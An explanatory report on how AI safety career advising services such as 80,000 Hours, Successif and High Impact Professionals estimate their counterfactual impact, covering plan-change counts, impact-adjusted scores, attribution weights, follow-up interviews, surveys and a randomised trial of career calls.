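# How AI Safety Career Advising Services Estimate Their Counterfactual Impact

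## What the services do and what they are trying to estimate

AI safety career advising services help people find work on reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. This work includes technical research into making AI systems behave as their developers intend, and governance, meaning the laws, policies and institutions that control how people build and use AI. Advisors discuss each person's options, suggest training, make introductions and point out vacancies. Donors fund the advice, which is free to the people who receive it.

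Donors and services both want to know a service's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the service. Someone who takes an AI safety job three months after an advising call may have taken it because of the call, or might have taken it anyway. Nobody can observe what that person would have done without the call, so every figure for counterfactual impact is an estimate.

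### Three services

80,000 Hours, Successif and High Impact Professionals (HIP) all have roots in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. They differ a good deal in size, whom they advise and how much of their work concerns AI.

80,000 Hours is the largest of these services. Its *Half-year update* for late 2025 lists 50 staff, 12 of them in career services. They run one-on-one advising, a job board and a headhunting service that finds candidates for hiring managers. Other teams produce a website, a podcast and videos. 80,000 Hours (2026) describes its audience as English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45.

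80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it spread its effort over many causes. In 2025 it announced a greater focus on AGI in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and the organisation thought it could plausibly arrive by 2030. Advising changed less than some other programmes because, 80,000 Hours said, advisors were already prioritising people interested in AI risk. The conversations still cover other subjects. 80,000 Hours' *Open position*, a 2026 recruitment notice, describes them as largely about AI safety, with a smaller share on biosecurity, nuclear risk and other areas.

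Successif began in May 2022, under the name EA Pathfinder, because its founders thought existing career advice served young people and neglected experienced ones. It asks for at least five years of professional experience. At first it covered six areas, from animal welfare to nuclear risk. In October 2023 it opened a programme for professionals moving into AI safety and governance, and from then on kept its one-on-one sessions mainly for them. Participants also get workshops, a peer-support group, mock interviews and help finding openings. According to Successif's *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising*, its advisors had led over 400 sessions with more than 200 people by July 2025, and they stay in touch with some of them for months.

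High Impact Professionals (HIP) also works with mid-career and senior professionals, but across causes. Its main offering is the Impact Accelerator Program, a free six-week course in which participants make a career plan and start acting on it. It also keeps a directory where employers can look for candidates and encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. In 2025, HIP ran all of this with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff and many volunteers. Giving What We Can's *High Impact Professionals*, a profile written for donors, lists global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks among HIP's fields. The 88 career transitions HIP had reported by 2025 span all of these fields, so 88 is not a total for AI safety alone.

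80,000 Hours has documented how it measures its effect far more fully than the other two have.

### What depends on the estimate

Successif's funding shows why a donor would care about counterfactual impact. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, began supporting the service in February 2023. It recommended two grants totalling $778,570, and in 2024 it added $1,149,000 over two years. A later grant had a different purpose. Good Ventures' *Successif* records $227,000 in June 2025 for RAISEimpact, a programme in which Successif advises AI safety organisations on their management.

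The grants that supported the career service total about $1.93 million. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 people entered AI safety after using the service. If none of them would have entered otherwise, each additional career cost about $32,000. If 54 would have entered anyway, only six careers were additional, and each cost about $320,000. The service would have the same 60 success stories in either case, so the stories alone can't show which figure is right.

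Coefficient Giving now makes this sort of comparison across many organisations. *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) announced $13,075,301 for 28 organisations after an open call that drew 474 applications. The call covered several causes, with global health the most common. The largest group of grants went to career advising and fellowship programmes in six countries, and the funder explicitly considered how many high-impact career transitions each of these could bring about for its budget. It also noticed that applicants monitor their outcomes in very different ways, and it is considering a project to set clearer standards. Without such standards, a programme that defines a transition generously can appear to cost less per transition than a better programme that counts strictly.

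HIP has a direct stake in how Coefficient Giving judges results. The funder's *RFP on Effective Careers* names HIP as a current grantee and puts forecasts of impact and cost-effectiveness first among the selection criteria.

Services also use these estimates to make internal decisions. 80,000 Hours was not raising money when it published its review of 2023 to mid-2025, but the review describes two decisions informed by estimates of impact. It paused headhunting in January 2021, partly because early data suggested that advising did more for the money, and restarted it in 2023. It also cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million after a 2025 analysis suggested that paid advertising was an expensive way to reach its most promising users.

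### What a service can change

A trajectory change is a lasting change of career direction that would not otherwise have happened. Successif mentions advising a school principal who received an offer to become a research manager at an AI governance think tank. This looks like a trajectory change, and it is one if the principal would have stayed in education without Successif. If the principal had already decided to leave and was reading job adverts, Successif may have had a smaller effect.

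Advising often just speeds up a career move that would have happened anyway. Successif lists "initial speedup" among the benefits of its advising, since an advisor who knows the field can save a newcomer weeks of sorting through courses and reading lists. Speed-ups are valuable, but a six-month speed-up and a career change that would not otherwise have happened both appear in the records as one person with a new job.

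Several organisations often contributed to the same career change. 80,000 Hours found it hard to separate even its own influences on a person. In *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014), it attributed career changes to a mixture of online research, coaching, events and contact with the community, and was unsure which mattered most. Separating the influences of different organisations is harder still. Successif encourages participants to apply to other groups' training programmes when they need them, and helps with the applications. When Successif introduced itself in 2023, a representative of HIP replied that HIP would be glad to see Successif find matches through HIP's directory. The same career change could then appear in the results of Successif, HIP and a training programme. An attribution weight is the fraction of a career change credited to one service.

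An advisee's effect on the field also depends on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the same work if the advisee had not taken the job. Successif warns its advisees that a single post in the field can attract hundreds of applicants, sometimes over a thousand. If the runner-up would have been nearly as good, even a real change in the advisee's career path may add little to the field.

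### Why the share who move is a poor guide

The easiest figure to collect is the share of advisees who end up in the field. This share is a poor measure of the advice's effect because of selection: people who seek advice on AI safety careers are already unusually likely to enter the field.

Successif described its AI programme as one for professionals "who know they want to work on" the catastrophic risks of AI. Successif reported that even earlier, when it still covered six areas, 38 of 102 former advisees had named AI safety as an interest when they applied. 80,000 Hours says on its application page, *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising*, that its calls are most helpful to people who already hope to work on a pressing problem, especially AI risk.

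The service then selects among those who apply. 80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications for advising in 2024 and held 1,317 calls, about one for every seven applications. It has since raised its bar for accepting applicants and begun to approach talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon, which may well be the right way to use advisors' limited time. But candidates who impress an advisor are likely to impress employers too, and many of them would have entered the field without help. Comparing advisees with rejected applicants would not isolate the effect of the advice, since the two groups differed before any advice was given.

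Selection might also work the other way. People who already have a job offer have little reason to book a career call, so a service may attract those who are motivated but stuck. The baseline for such people could be lower than their qualifications suggest. It is hard to know which effect is stronger without a comparison group. In 2024, for example, 43 of the 130 participants in High Impact Professionals' accelerator moved into careers the organization counts as high-impact. That share is impressive if only one in twenty would have moved without the course, but if a third would have moved anyway, the course did not increase the number who did.

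### An invented example

In an invented example, a service advises 100 people, and 30 of them enter AI safety and work in it for ten years each. Suppose someone could see what these 30 would have done without the service. Eighteen would have entered at the same time, six would have entered two years later, and six would never have entered.

| Advisees | Entry without the service | Years each works with the service | Years each would have worked without it | Person-years added |
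|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | At the same time | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | Two years later | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| 6 | Never | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| 30 in all | | 300 in total | 228 in total | 72 |

The raw count is 300 person-years of work, but the service added 72 (6 × 10 plus 6 × 2), a little under a quarter of that. Of all advisees, 30% entered the field, and 24% would have done so without advice.

Most of the 72 comes from the six people who would never have entered without help, and they are the hardest to identify. If three of them would have entered at the same time anyway, the total falls from 72 to 42, so correcting a mistake about three people in a hundred lowers the estimated effect by over 40%.

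The estimate of 12 person-years from speed-ups also depends on assuming that everyone leaves the field on a fixed date, so that a later start means a shorter career. If the six late starters would still have worked their full ten years, starting two years later, the service has added no person-years and has only made the work happen two years earlier. Whether that has any value depends on how urgent the work is. 80,000 Hours values it highly. A growing belief that transformative AI might come soon was one of its reasons for restarting headhunting, which can fill jobs quickly.

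### The judgements behind any estimate

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a service's advice, so the service has to reconstruct it. To estimate its impact, it must answer four questions: did the person make a career move, would they have made it anyway, who would otherwise have held the job, and how valuable is the work?

A service can be wrong about whether someone made a career transition, because people accept offers that fall through and announce plans they later drop. In its 2025 figures, High Impact Professionals removed a few transitions it had counted earlier because they had not materialised. To estimate whether and when people would have made the transition anyway, services usually ask the advisees themselves, who have to imagine what they would have done without help.

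Advisees can seldom know who would otherwise have held the job, though employers may have a better idea. 80,000 Hours reports 15 cases in 2025 in which its headhunters' searches led someone to take a role that probably would not have been filled otherwise. As evidence, it says that the employer was not considering the person and that the person had not applied by another route. This is good evidence that the person would not otherwise have got the job, but weaker evidence that the job would have stayed empty.

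The value of the work is the least settled of the four. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) lists how much to value different types of career shift among the funder's main uncertainties. Person-years avoid the issue by treating every year in the field as equally valuable. 80,000 Hours does not believe they are, and its strategy is based partly on the assumption that career impact is often heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people account for a large part of the total. If so, most of the value of the 60 person-years in the invented example could come from one of the six people, and the estimate would depend heavily on whether the service had judged that person's case correctly.

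## Counting and weighting what advisees report

80,000 Hours first estimated its total impact by multiplying the number of people who said it had changed their plans by the average value of a change. It counted the people every month and estimated the average value every year or two, allowing for changes that other groups would have caused anyway. This kept the hardest judgements out of the monthly figures, but it also meant that the monthly count did not measure counterfactual impact.

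### Significant plan changes

80,000 Hours counted "significant plan changes". *New definition of a significant plan change* counted one when a person told the organisation that it had caused them to change their intended career path in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. The person had to answer yes to a survey question, name their old and new paths, and say what prompted the change, such as an article or a coaching session (advising was then called coaching).

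Advisees counted even if they had only formed an intention, such as a student with no plans who settled on a path or an academic who decided to move from maths to economics. Someone who stayed in the same career but gave an extra 10% of their income to charity also counted. People who only felt surer of a decision they had already made did not count.

The earlier definition required a shift of 20 percentage points in credence, the probability a person assigns to taking an option. In 2014, 80,000 Hours gave the example of someone who moves from a 55% to a 75% chance of choosing medical school over law school. Such shifts proved hard to measure, and 80,000 Hours came to think that the definition confused causation with attribution. The new wording didn't fully resolve this confusion, because someone can truthfully say that an article changed their plans even if a friend would have persuaded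 them a month later.

80,000 Hours' *We've caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015) describes how the organisation counted people who changed their career plans because of it. A survey ran from November 2014 to early March 2015, with a $200 prize for one respondent drawn at random. Of the 218 responses, 85 said that 80,000 Hours had caused a significant change in the respondent's career plans. Staff removed 13 people they had counted the year before and 18 whose answers didn't meet the definition, mostly because they described no specific change, which left 54. Staff found 27 more through other surveys, coaching feedback and their own knowledge. Together, these 81 people raised the running total from 107 to 188.

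The exclusions were cautious, since staff thought some of the 18 would have qualified if asked for more detail. But none of the exclusions was based on what people would have done without 80,000 Hours. The results also provide little evidence about advising, because 39 of the 54 named online research as the main trigger and only two named coaching. 80,000 Hours had spent about a third as much time on coaching in 2014 as in 2013.

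### One score for two judgements

A plain count treats a new donor and a new AI safety researcher as equal. In October 2015 80,000 Hours therefore began to score each plan change by how much extra counterfactual impact it expected. 80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes* gives typical cases:

| Score | Typical case in 2015 |
|---|---|
| 10 | Moved to a highly effective organisation, or began donating over $100,000 a year, in large part because of 80,000 Hours |
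| 1 | Pledged a share of income to charity, or began building skills to work on a pressing problem |
| 0.1 | Began building useful skills, with less obvious focus on a pressing problem |

The sum of the scores was the number of impact-adjusted significant plan changes (IASPC). 80,000 Hours recorded 353 new plan changes in 2015, nearly five times the 74 it recorded in 2014, but the adjusted total only slightly more than doubled, from 148.7 to 326.9. The average score fell from about 2.0 to 0.9, as the organisation recorded many more changes that it thought less valuable.

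By 2018 the scale ran through 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and scores could be negative. In notes to its review of that year, 80,000 Hours described a typical 100 as someone who took a promising position in one of its priority careers, such as AI strategy researcher at OpenAI, in significant part because of its help. Someone starting graduate school and aiming to work on AI safety might score 10. Only one person had ever scored 1,000. Scores were added together, so two 10s and a 1 made 21 points.

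Each score combined two judgements: how much the person's impact had increased, and how likely the change was to have happened anyway. In effect, the score was the gain multiplied by the chance that it depended on 80,000 Hours. Suppose one person's change is worth 100 points but had a 90% chance of happening anyway, while another's is worth 12.5 points and had a 20% chance. Both score 10:

- 100 × (1 − 0.9) = 10
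- 12.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 10

If the service has underestimated each chance of the change happening anyway by five percentage points, the first person's score should be 5 rather than 10, while the second's should be about 9.4. Someone who saw only the two 10s could not tell which depended more on the counterfactual judgement. 80,000 Hours' description of a 10 covered both people with roughly a one-in-ten chance of succeeding in a 100-point career and people with "a less convincing counterfactual story".

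For large scores, 80,000 Hours staff spoke to the people concerned and usually asked relevant organisations and donors how valuable the change was. If someone was entering AI safety research, staff would ask a couple of researchers to guess the person's potential. They lowered the score if the person didn't follow through, and deliberately scored uncertain plans below their estimated value. Even so, the 2018 figures turned out to be too high. 80,000 Hours decided in 2019 to replace IASPC with DIPYs, which were based on in-depth study of a small number of cases, and a simpler count of everyone who met fixed criteria.

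### The 30% threshold

The simpler count covers what 80,000 Hours calls criteria-based plan changes. To be counted, a person must have taken a different job or graduate course and think there is at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. This is stricter than the standard for a significant plan change because intending to change is not enough, and the person must estimate how likely they were to make the change anyway. *80,000 Hours Annual Review* (Todd, 2021) reported 188 criteria-based plan changes for 2020. The 2015 total was also 188, but this is a coincidence, and the two figures count different things.

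In the 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, and 266 of them met the criteria. A person counts as one even if they think there was a 70% chance they would have made the same move anyway, so 266 is not the number of career changes that 80,000 Hours caused.

If the answers are accurate, the expected number of moves caused is the sum of the probabilities these people gave. Each probability is between 0.3 and 1, so the sum is between about 80 (0.3 × 266) and 266. An average of 0.5 would give 133. Publishing the average alongside the count would greatly narrow the range.

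The threshold also leaves out some real effects. If 100 people each took a new job and thought there was a 20% chance they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours, the expected number of moves caused would be 20, but none would count. The question also handles speed-ups poorly, since someone who would have made the same move a year later could reasonably answer either way.

The count also does not distinguish minor improvements from major ones. Staff who read the 266 responses judged 19 to be the most impressive cases of counterfactual impact and another 69 to be moderately impressive, but each of the remaining 178 counted equally toward the total. The responses also span all the problems 80,000 Hours covered, and respondents most often credited the website, so the count does not estimate the effect of advising on AI safety.

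### What 80,000 Hours reports now

In its review covering 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reports the measures it considers most informative for each programme, and the text contains no new criteria-based count. For advising, the measures are the numbers of applications and calls, and a usefulness rating, which averaged 6.03 out of 7 in 2024 after staying between 5.88 and 5.98 in the previous four years. The rating shows that people like the calls, but an advisee may give a 7 to a call that confirmed a plan they would have carried out anyway.

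80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who found an opportunity on its job board in 2024 and went on to get it, including some volunteer projects and grants. It thinks the true number could be up to three times higher, because people report late or not at all. But the count also includes some people who would have seen the same vacancy elsewhere.

The headhunting figures come closest to a counterfactual measure. From the programme's restart in 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements (about one for every 20 searches) in which the search had made some difference to who got the job.

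80,000 Hours' newer half-year update, for late 2025, also tracks activity. It reports that all four advisors met their fourth-quarter targets, while the job board missed its target for clicks on vacancies. 80,000 Hours had also launched a trial version of a user portal that tracks job applications, which might eventually show what users applied for and when. That would be useful evidence about whether they were already moving into a field before their call.

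### Attribution weights

A service can avoid both the merged score and the threshold by stating its share of the credit as a separate number. 80,000 Hours did this for donations in 2014. Of the 107 people whose plans it had recorded as changed, 39 were earning to give (taking well-paid work in order to donate). They expected to give more than £2.5 million over three years and attributed £700,000 of it to 80,000 Hours, an average weight of about 28%. They had already given £200,000 and attributed £70,000 of that, or 35%, to 80,000 Hours.

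Whether the expected donations exceeded the costs depended on the weight. 80,000 Hours put its total costs to date at about £370,000, including what its staff might have donated had they taken better-paid jobs. The expected donations were nearly double the costs at a weight of 28%, but at 14% they would have been £350,000, less than the costs. The comparison did not adjust for biased reporting, for donations arriving later than the costs, or for other good work the donors might have done. It also left out donations after the three years and everyone who was not earning to give, so it could have overstated or understated the benefit.

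Impact Academy, which runs training programmes, weights careers by scoring each participant's expected career contribution before and after the programme. In its example, a fellow named Alice starts at 2 because staff think she may have an impactful career but is unlikely to pursue one of their priority paths. Afterwards she is applying for a full-time junior role in such a path, and staff raise her score to 10. They ask Alice and themselves how much of the change was due to the programme and decide on 10%, which gives (10 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.8.

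Because the steps are separate, donors can replace any number they doubt. Raising Alice's starting score from 2 to 3 lowers the result only from 0.8 to 0.7, but raising the weight from 10% to 20% doubles it to 1.6. The weight, which is the least certain number, therefore has the most influence. The choice of method also matters a lot. 80,000 Hours' criteria would exclude Alice, since 10% is below the threshold and she has not yet taken a job.

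Dividing credit in this way is ambiguous. "10% due to the programme" might mean that there was a one-in-ten chance Alice would not have changed without it, or that the programme deserves a tenth of the credit for a change to which several groups contributed. The arithmetic is the same either way, but only the first is an estimate of counterfactual impact.

### High Impact Professionals and Successif

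High Impact Professionals also converts its results into dollars. For 2025, it reported more than 50 high-impact career transitions, about 70 new giving pledges and $2.5 million of counterfactual impact. It put its impact multiplier at 16.2, which implies costs of roughly $154,000.

The dollar total covers all of HIP's activities, so dividing $2.5 million by 50 would not give the value of a career transition. High Impact Professionals (2024) said in an earlier funding appeal that its total for that year combined transitions with pledges. HIP does not split the $2.5 million between them in its summary for 2025, but it projects that pledges made through its pledge club will move more money to charities than HIP spends in a year, so pledges alone account for a noticeable part of the multiplier.

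To estimate counterfactual impact from the 50 transitions, HIP also needs a discount for people who would have moved anyway. HIP does not give its discount for careers in the summary, and leaves the details of its measurement to the full report. In 2025, HIP removed transitions that never materialised. This made its record of who moved more accurate, but it cannot replace the discount because it does not show why people moved.

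The latest totals from High Impact Professionals (HIP) are also raw counts. In recruitment notices from 2026, HIP reports that it has supported over 140 career changes since it began, and that 79 of the 359 participants (22%) in the first seven rounds of its accelerator had moved into high-impact careers. The accelerator figure has no comparison group.

Successif has published less about its methods. In 2023 it said that it had interviewed 24 past advisees in depth and ran an anonymous survey twice a year. It was drawing on 102 former advisees at the time, so the interviews covered at most about a quarter of them. One reader pointed out that people often feel much improved after management training without being demonstrably better managers, and hoped to see how far Successif's coaching shaped careers. The interviews could help answer that if they covered what advisees had planned before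 the advice, but Successif did not say what it asked or how it chose the 24.

Two years later, Successif described several advisees who had received offers from AI safety organisations, including a digital designer who became a project director. Neither account explains how Successif estimates what its advisees would have done without it, or gives a figure for its counterfactual impact.

### How far to trust the answers

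All of these methods depend on what advisees report, and many advisees never report anything. Missing answers can make a count too low, and can make a percentage too high if people who benefited are more likely to reply. HIP knew of 12 hires through its directory by late 2024 and expected the true number to be higher, because not everyone reports back. In the 2015 survey, 39% of respondents reported a changed plan, but the share among all the website's readers may have been lower. The 2022 survey has the same problem, because 80,000 Hours (2022) invited anyone who had ever interacted with it to spend about 20 minutes answering optional questions.

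People may also want to please the service that helped them. The 2022 invitation said their answers would inform decisions about whether to expand or close programmes, which gives grateful users some reason to be generous. In 2014 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the people who reported changing their plans were its supporters and about a quarter of them knew its staff personally. It noted that people may also understate how much others influence their decisions, but judged that its own influence was more likely to be overstated. Successif's anonymous survey should reduce the pressure to please, but anonymous answers are hard to match with what people go on to do.

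Even honest advisees may not know what they would otherwise have done. One of HIP's case studies concerns someone who had left AI safety for three years to focus on meditation. After the accelerator they got a contract with Utah's Office of AI Policy, and they described HIP's support as pivotal in clarifying their goals and restarting their job search. Given their background, they might have returned to the field a year later without HIP, but they can hardly know. Other influences make the question harder. 80,000 Hours reported that 59% of respondents to the 2022 survey said the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and an online forum, had also influenced their career plans. A respondent who imagines a world without 80,000 Hours has to guess how much of its work other groups would have done.

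Asking advisees is still useful, partly because a survey can reach over a thousand people with little effort, while 80,000 Hours' in-depth case studies take hundreds of hours. Advisees also know things that employment records don't show, such as which offers they turned down and what they had been planning before the call. Caleb, whom 80,000 Hours described in 2018, was a policy advisor in the New Zealand government who wanted to work on reducing existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). After being advised, he began a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown University. He estimated an under 50% chance that he would have been on this path without 80,000 Hours. Otherwise, he thought, he would probably have been taking a less prestigious degree in New Zealand or still working in government there, with the same long-term aim. Given his answer, an evaluator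 can't credit 80,000 Hours with his whole career in the field, and could hardly have learned this without asking him.

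## Checking the reports with interviews and trials

Evaluators who doubt an advisee's account can question the person more closely, or compare advisees with similar people who asked for advice and didn't get it. Closer questioning led 80,000 Hours to conclude in 2019 that it had claimed too much impact. The charity Animal Advocacy Careers compared the two groups in a randomised trial of career calls much like those of 80,000 Hours.

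### Ajeya Cotra's follow-up interviews

80,000 Hours aimed in 2018 to produce more plan changes with an IASPC score of 100, according to the *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review*. Much of the total therefore depended on a few people and how well staff had judged what each of them would otherwise have done.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked some of the people behind the top plan changes in that review for more detail about what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. According to *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours' public list of its errors, some of them said the service had played a significantly smaller role than the review had claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated 80,000 Hours' impact on the plan changes it tracked by a factor of two.

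80,000 Hours then re-examined its earlier scores and found that five changes it had rated 100 or more failed its new standard. It concluded that it had overestimated how easily it could cause a trajectory change, especially among people who already had ties to effective altruism, because that community often helps people change careers without help from 80,000 Hours. The organisation was unsure how far to lower its estimates, though it believed its new standard was close to Cotra's.

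The factor of two is Cotra's estimate for the tracked changes as a group, so a donor can't correct individual scores by halving each one. Some changes may have deserved nearly all of their original credit and others very little. 80,000 Hours does not say how many people Cotra spoke to or how Cotra chose them, and those people were still guessing what would have happened without the service. But Cotra asked them more detailed questions and didn't work for the service that had helped them.

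80,000 Hours found other faults when it reviewed its methods. When it valued speed-ups, it had not properly allowed for the career capital (skills, contacts and credentials) that people would have gained in the meantime. Suppose someone enters AI governance two years early and works in it for ten years. Without the service, they would have spent those two years in a government job, and the experience would have made each of the remaining eight years 10% more productive. The service therefore added 1.2 years' worth of work (10 − 8 × 1.1), while a simple speed-up calculation would give two.

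80,000 Hours decided that its estimates of opportunity cost (what its advisees and its own resources could have achieved in other uses) were conceptually confused, probably in a way that made it look more cost-effective than it was. Its case studies often sounded more optimistic than staff intended. But staff had also gradually become stricter about which changes deserved a score of 10, and the organisation thought this made its 2018 count of those changes about 20% too low. Many donors had not found the scores useful.

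### Deeper case studies and DIPYs

80,000 Hours used about one full-time staff year to develop the criteria-based count and investigate more closely the top plan changes, the few that account for most of the expected value. Staff began requiring stronger evidence that a trajectory change had happened. They also started work on a new case-study template with more detailed questions about other influences and what the person would otherwise have done. The organization's review of 2019 included a seven-page summary of changes to its estimates of past impact (80,000 Hours, 2020).

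80,000 Hours valued top plan changes in discounted, impact-adjusted peak years, or DIPYs. A peak year is roughly a year of work at the height of someone's career. Years spent on more valuable work count for more because of the impact adjustment, and years further in the future count for less because of the discounting. The estimate also accounts for the fraction of the change that 80,000 Hours caused.

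An example with invented numbers shows how these steps fit together:

1. A new AI governance researcher is expected to do the equivalent of 10 peak years of work.
2. Evaluators judge the work to be 1.5 times as valuable as their benchmark, which makes 15 impact-adjusted years.
3. Much of the work lies far in the future, so they discount the 15 years to 9.
4. They think 80,000 Hours caused a third of the change, and credit it with 3 DIPYs.

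The unit makes it easier to compare a speed-up with a change of direction, but evaluators still have to use the case study to work out what fraction of the change 80,000 Hours caused.

Staff at 80,000 Hours have acknowledged several faults in this system. The figures lag by years and take hundreds of hours to assemble. Evaluators often disagree with each other about the same case, and may disagree with their own earlier ratings. The organisation's own staff conduct most of the case study interviews, which may encourage generous answers. It can't publish the case studies, so donors can't check the ratings. DIPYs also capture only a small fraction of the organisation's impact.

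Estimates kept changing under the new system. In the 2020 review, Todd reported 12 new top plan changes and the removal of an old one that, on review, no longer met the criteria. Todd also lowered the estimated number of plan changes per full-time staff member for 2018–2019 by 20% and raised the estimate for 2016–2017. Revisions in both directions are consistent with an honest process, but they also suggest that figures for the most recent year or two are provisional.

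### Open Philanthropy's survey

80,000 Hours considers other evidence alongside DIPYs, including a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020. Most of the 217 respondents were involved or interested in longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-run future and includes AI safety. Eli Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that Open Philanthropy invited people mainly because it or its advisors expected their careers to do an unusual amount of good. Open Philanthropy had estimated that the questions would take two hours, but Rose guessed that the median respondent spent closer to three.

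The survey first asked people to think of anything since their teens, such as a friend, a book or a job, that had increased their expected positive impact compared with peers of similar ability and background. From these they chose the four that had mattered most. They saw a list of 34 organisations, publications and discussion groups only after making these choices, and then rated how much each had helped or hindered them. Open Philanthropy gave 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", with matching negative scores for hindrance. It also gave more weight to respondents whose careers it thought most valuable.

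80,000 Hours ranked among the strongest influences by several of these measures, including those based on answers people gave before they saw the list. These unprompted answers matter because seeing the list changed some results a great deal. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when respondents chose from the list, but 13th or 15th when they named influences unaided. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth contradicted themselves by naming an influence among their top four and later ranking it below one they had left out of the four.

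Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, a larger, open survey of the effective altruism community from the same year, had broadly similar results. The 80,000 Hours website was named among the largest influences on their ability to do good by 37.1% of respondents, just behind personal contacts at 38.7%, and 20.6% named its podcast.

Together the two surveys are good evidence that 80,000 Hours influenced many people in the field, including people a well-informed funder thought promising. They are much weaker evidence about how many careers it changed. Open Philanthropy asked whether another event could have had a similar effect, but its published rankings add up mentions and ratings. No single influence received 10% of the total points in its survey, which suggests that many respondents had other routes into the field. Rose also describes the data as mainly about success stories. People who took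 advice and then left the field, or never entered it, were unlikely to be invited to respond.

The survey provides little information about advising in particular. When respondents named 80,000 Hours' coaching as a top factor, Open Philanthropy usually split the credit equally between the organisation and the individual coach. The survey was also less independent than Cotra's interviews, since leaders of 80,000 Hours, among others, commented on its design.

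### A randomised trial of career calls

Neither interviews nor surveys show what happens to similar people who get no advice. Animal Advocacy Careers tried to find out by inviting people to apply for a one-hour advising call, similar in style to those of 80,000 Hours, and randomly assigning the 134 applicants to two groups. It offered a call to 68 of them, of whom 62 took it up, and sent the other 66 an email apologising that it couldn't provide the service. Because assignment was random, the two groups should have been alike on average in motivation and talent. The charity registered its plans for the study in advance. It compared everyone who was offered a call, whether or not they took it, with everyone who wasn't, excluding only people who didn't give usable answers.

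Six months after each person applied, a survey measured four outcomes:

- **Attitudes**, such as views on which causes matter most, showed no clear effect.
- **Career plans** changed more in the invited group, but the difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain it.
- **Career-related behaviours**, such as applying for jobs or joining a directory of candidates, scored 1.05 points higher on average in the invited group. About one in ten more people reported a new role that they thought would help them do good for animals.
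- **Self-assessed expected impact** was 0.48 points higher, roughly as if a quarter of the group had moved up one step on the scale, for example from "no change" to "somewhat higher impact".

The charity thought these results would be impressive if the calls had caused them, although it had predicted larger effects. It also warned readers not to take the figures for individual behaviours literally, since few of those differences were significant.

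The charity ran a parallel trial of a nine-week online course, inviting 161 of the 321 applicants. The course ended with help to make a career plan, so it somewhat resembles High Impact Professionals' accelerator. Career plans scored 0.67 points higher among invited applicants than among the rest, and about one in ten more people reported a substantial change to their long-term plans. Only 42 people finished the whole course. The charity guessed that the calls helped each participant slightly more and that the course was slightly more cost-effective, but the two services had attracted different kinds of people.

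### Why the results are uncertain

The most serious problem was differential attrition, in which more people drop out of one arm of a trial than the other. Many participants never completed the second survey, and more of them were in the control group. Suppose there are 60 people in each group, the calls have no effect, and 15 people in each group find a new job. Everyone in the invited group replies, so its rate is 25%. If 20 people in the control group don't reply, and nine of them had found jobs, only six of the remaining 40 report one. The control group's rate then appears to be 15%, and the calls seem to have raised employment by ten percentage points. If none of the 20 had found jobs, the control group's rate would appear to be 37.5%, and the calls would seem harmful.

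A commenter who had helped with the study recalled that the people remaining in one group differed from those remaining in the other in traits the calls could not have affected, which suggests that dropout was not random. The commenter doubted that anyone could be confident the services had any effect. Statistical methods can set limits on the bias by assuming the best and worst outcomes for those who dropped out, but with this much attrition the limits would be very wide.

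Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data with different methods. It found effects of similar size, but none of the differences was statistically significant. After further analyses, Animal Advocacy Careers was somewhat reassured that the services were responsible.

A trial this small could miss a real effect, so a lack of significance does not show that the calls failed. Suppose 20% of the control group and 30% of the invited group found a new role, and that everybody replied. With 66 and 68 people in the groups, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −5 to +25 percentage points. That result would be consistent with the service having no effect or a very large one.

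The LinkedIn comparison avoids some of these problems. The charity looked up the roles participants appeared to hold when they applied and again in late July or early August 2021, 7.5 to 13 months later. Nobody had to answer a survey, so differential attrition and the wish to please an advisor could not distort the results in the same way. The charity found the results promising, but rating the roles was subjective, and most people need more than a year to carry out a change of plan. The commenter suggested repeating the exercise later, with a rater who did not know which group each person was in.

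Even Animal Advocacy Careers came to rely on judgement for its main estimate. By 2023 it was counting job placements and adjusting each for its importance and for what would otherwise have happened. On this basis, Charity Entrepreneurship's *Charity evaluation Animal Advocacy Careers* reported a benefit of about $2.60 for every dollar spent, but recommended confidence intervals and a detailed rubric for the counterfactual judgements. The review was not fully independent, since Charity Entrepreneurship's incubation programme had helped to found the charity.

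### From animal advocacy to AI safety

The calls in the trial were similar in length and format to AI safety advising calls, and the callers, like many people who use AI safety advising, tended to know about effective altruism already. The trial is therefore some evidence that a single conversation can prompt people to apply for jobs or talk to others about their plans. It is much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in AI safety.

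One difference is how long a career move takes. Someone who wants to do technical AI safety research may need a further degree or long retraining, and 80,000 Hours once estimated that a plan change with a score of 10 took one to three years. A six-month survey would miss most of these changes. The job markets may differ too. Animal advocacy organisations have described a lack of qualified applicants as one of their main constraints, whereas some AI safety posts attract hundreds of candidates. The same increase in applications could therefore lead to fewer people getting new jobs in AI safety.

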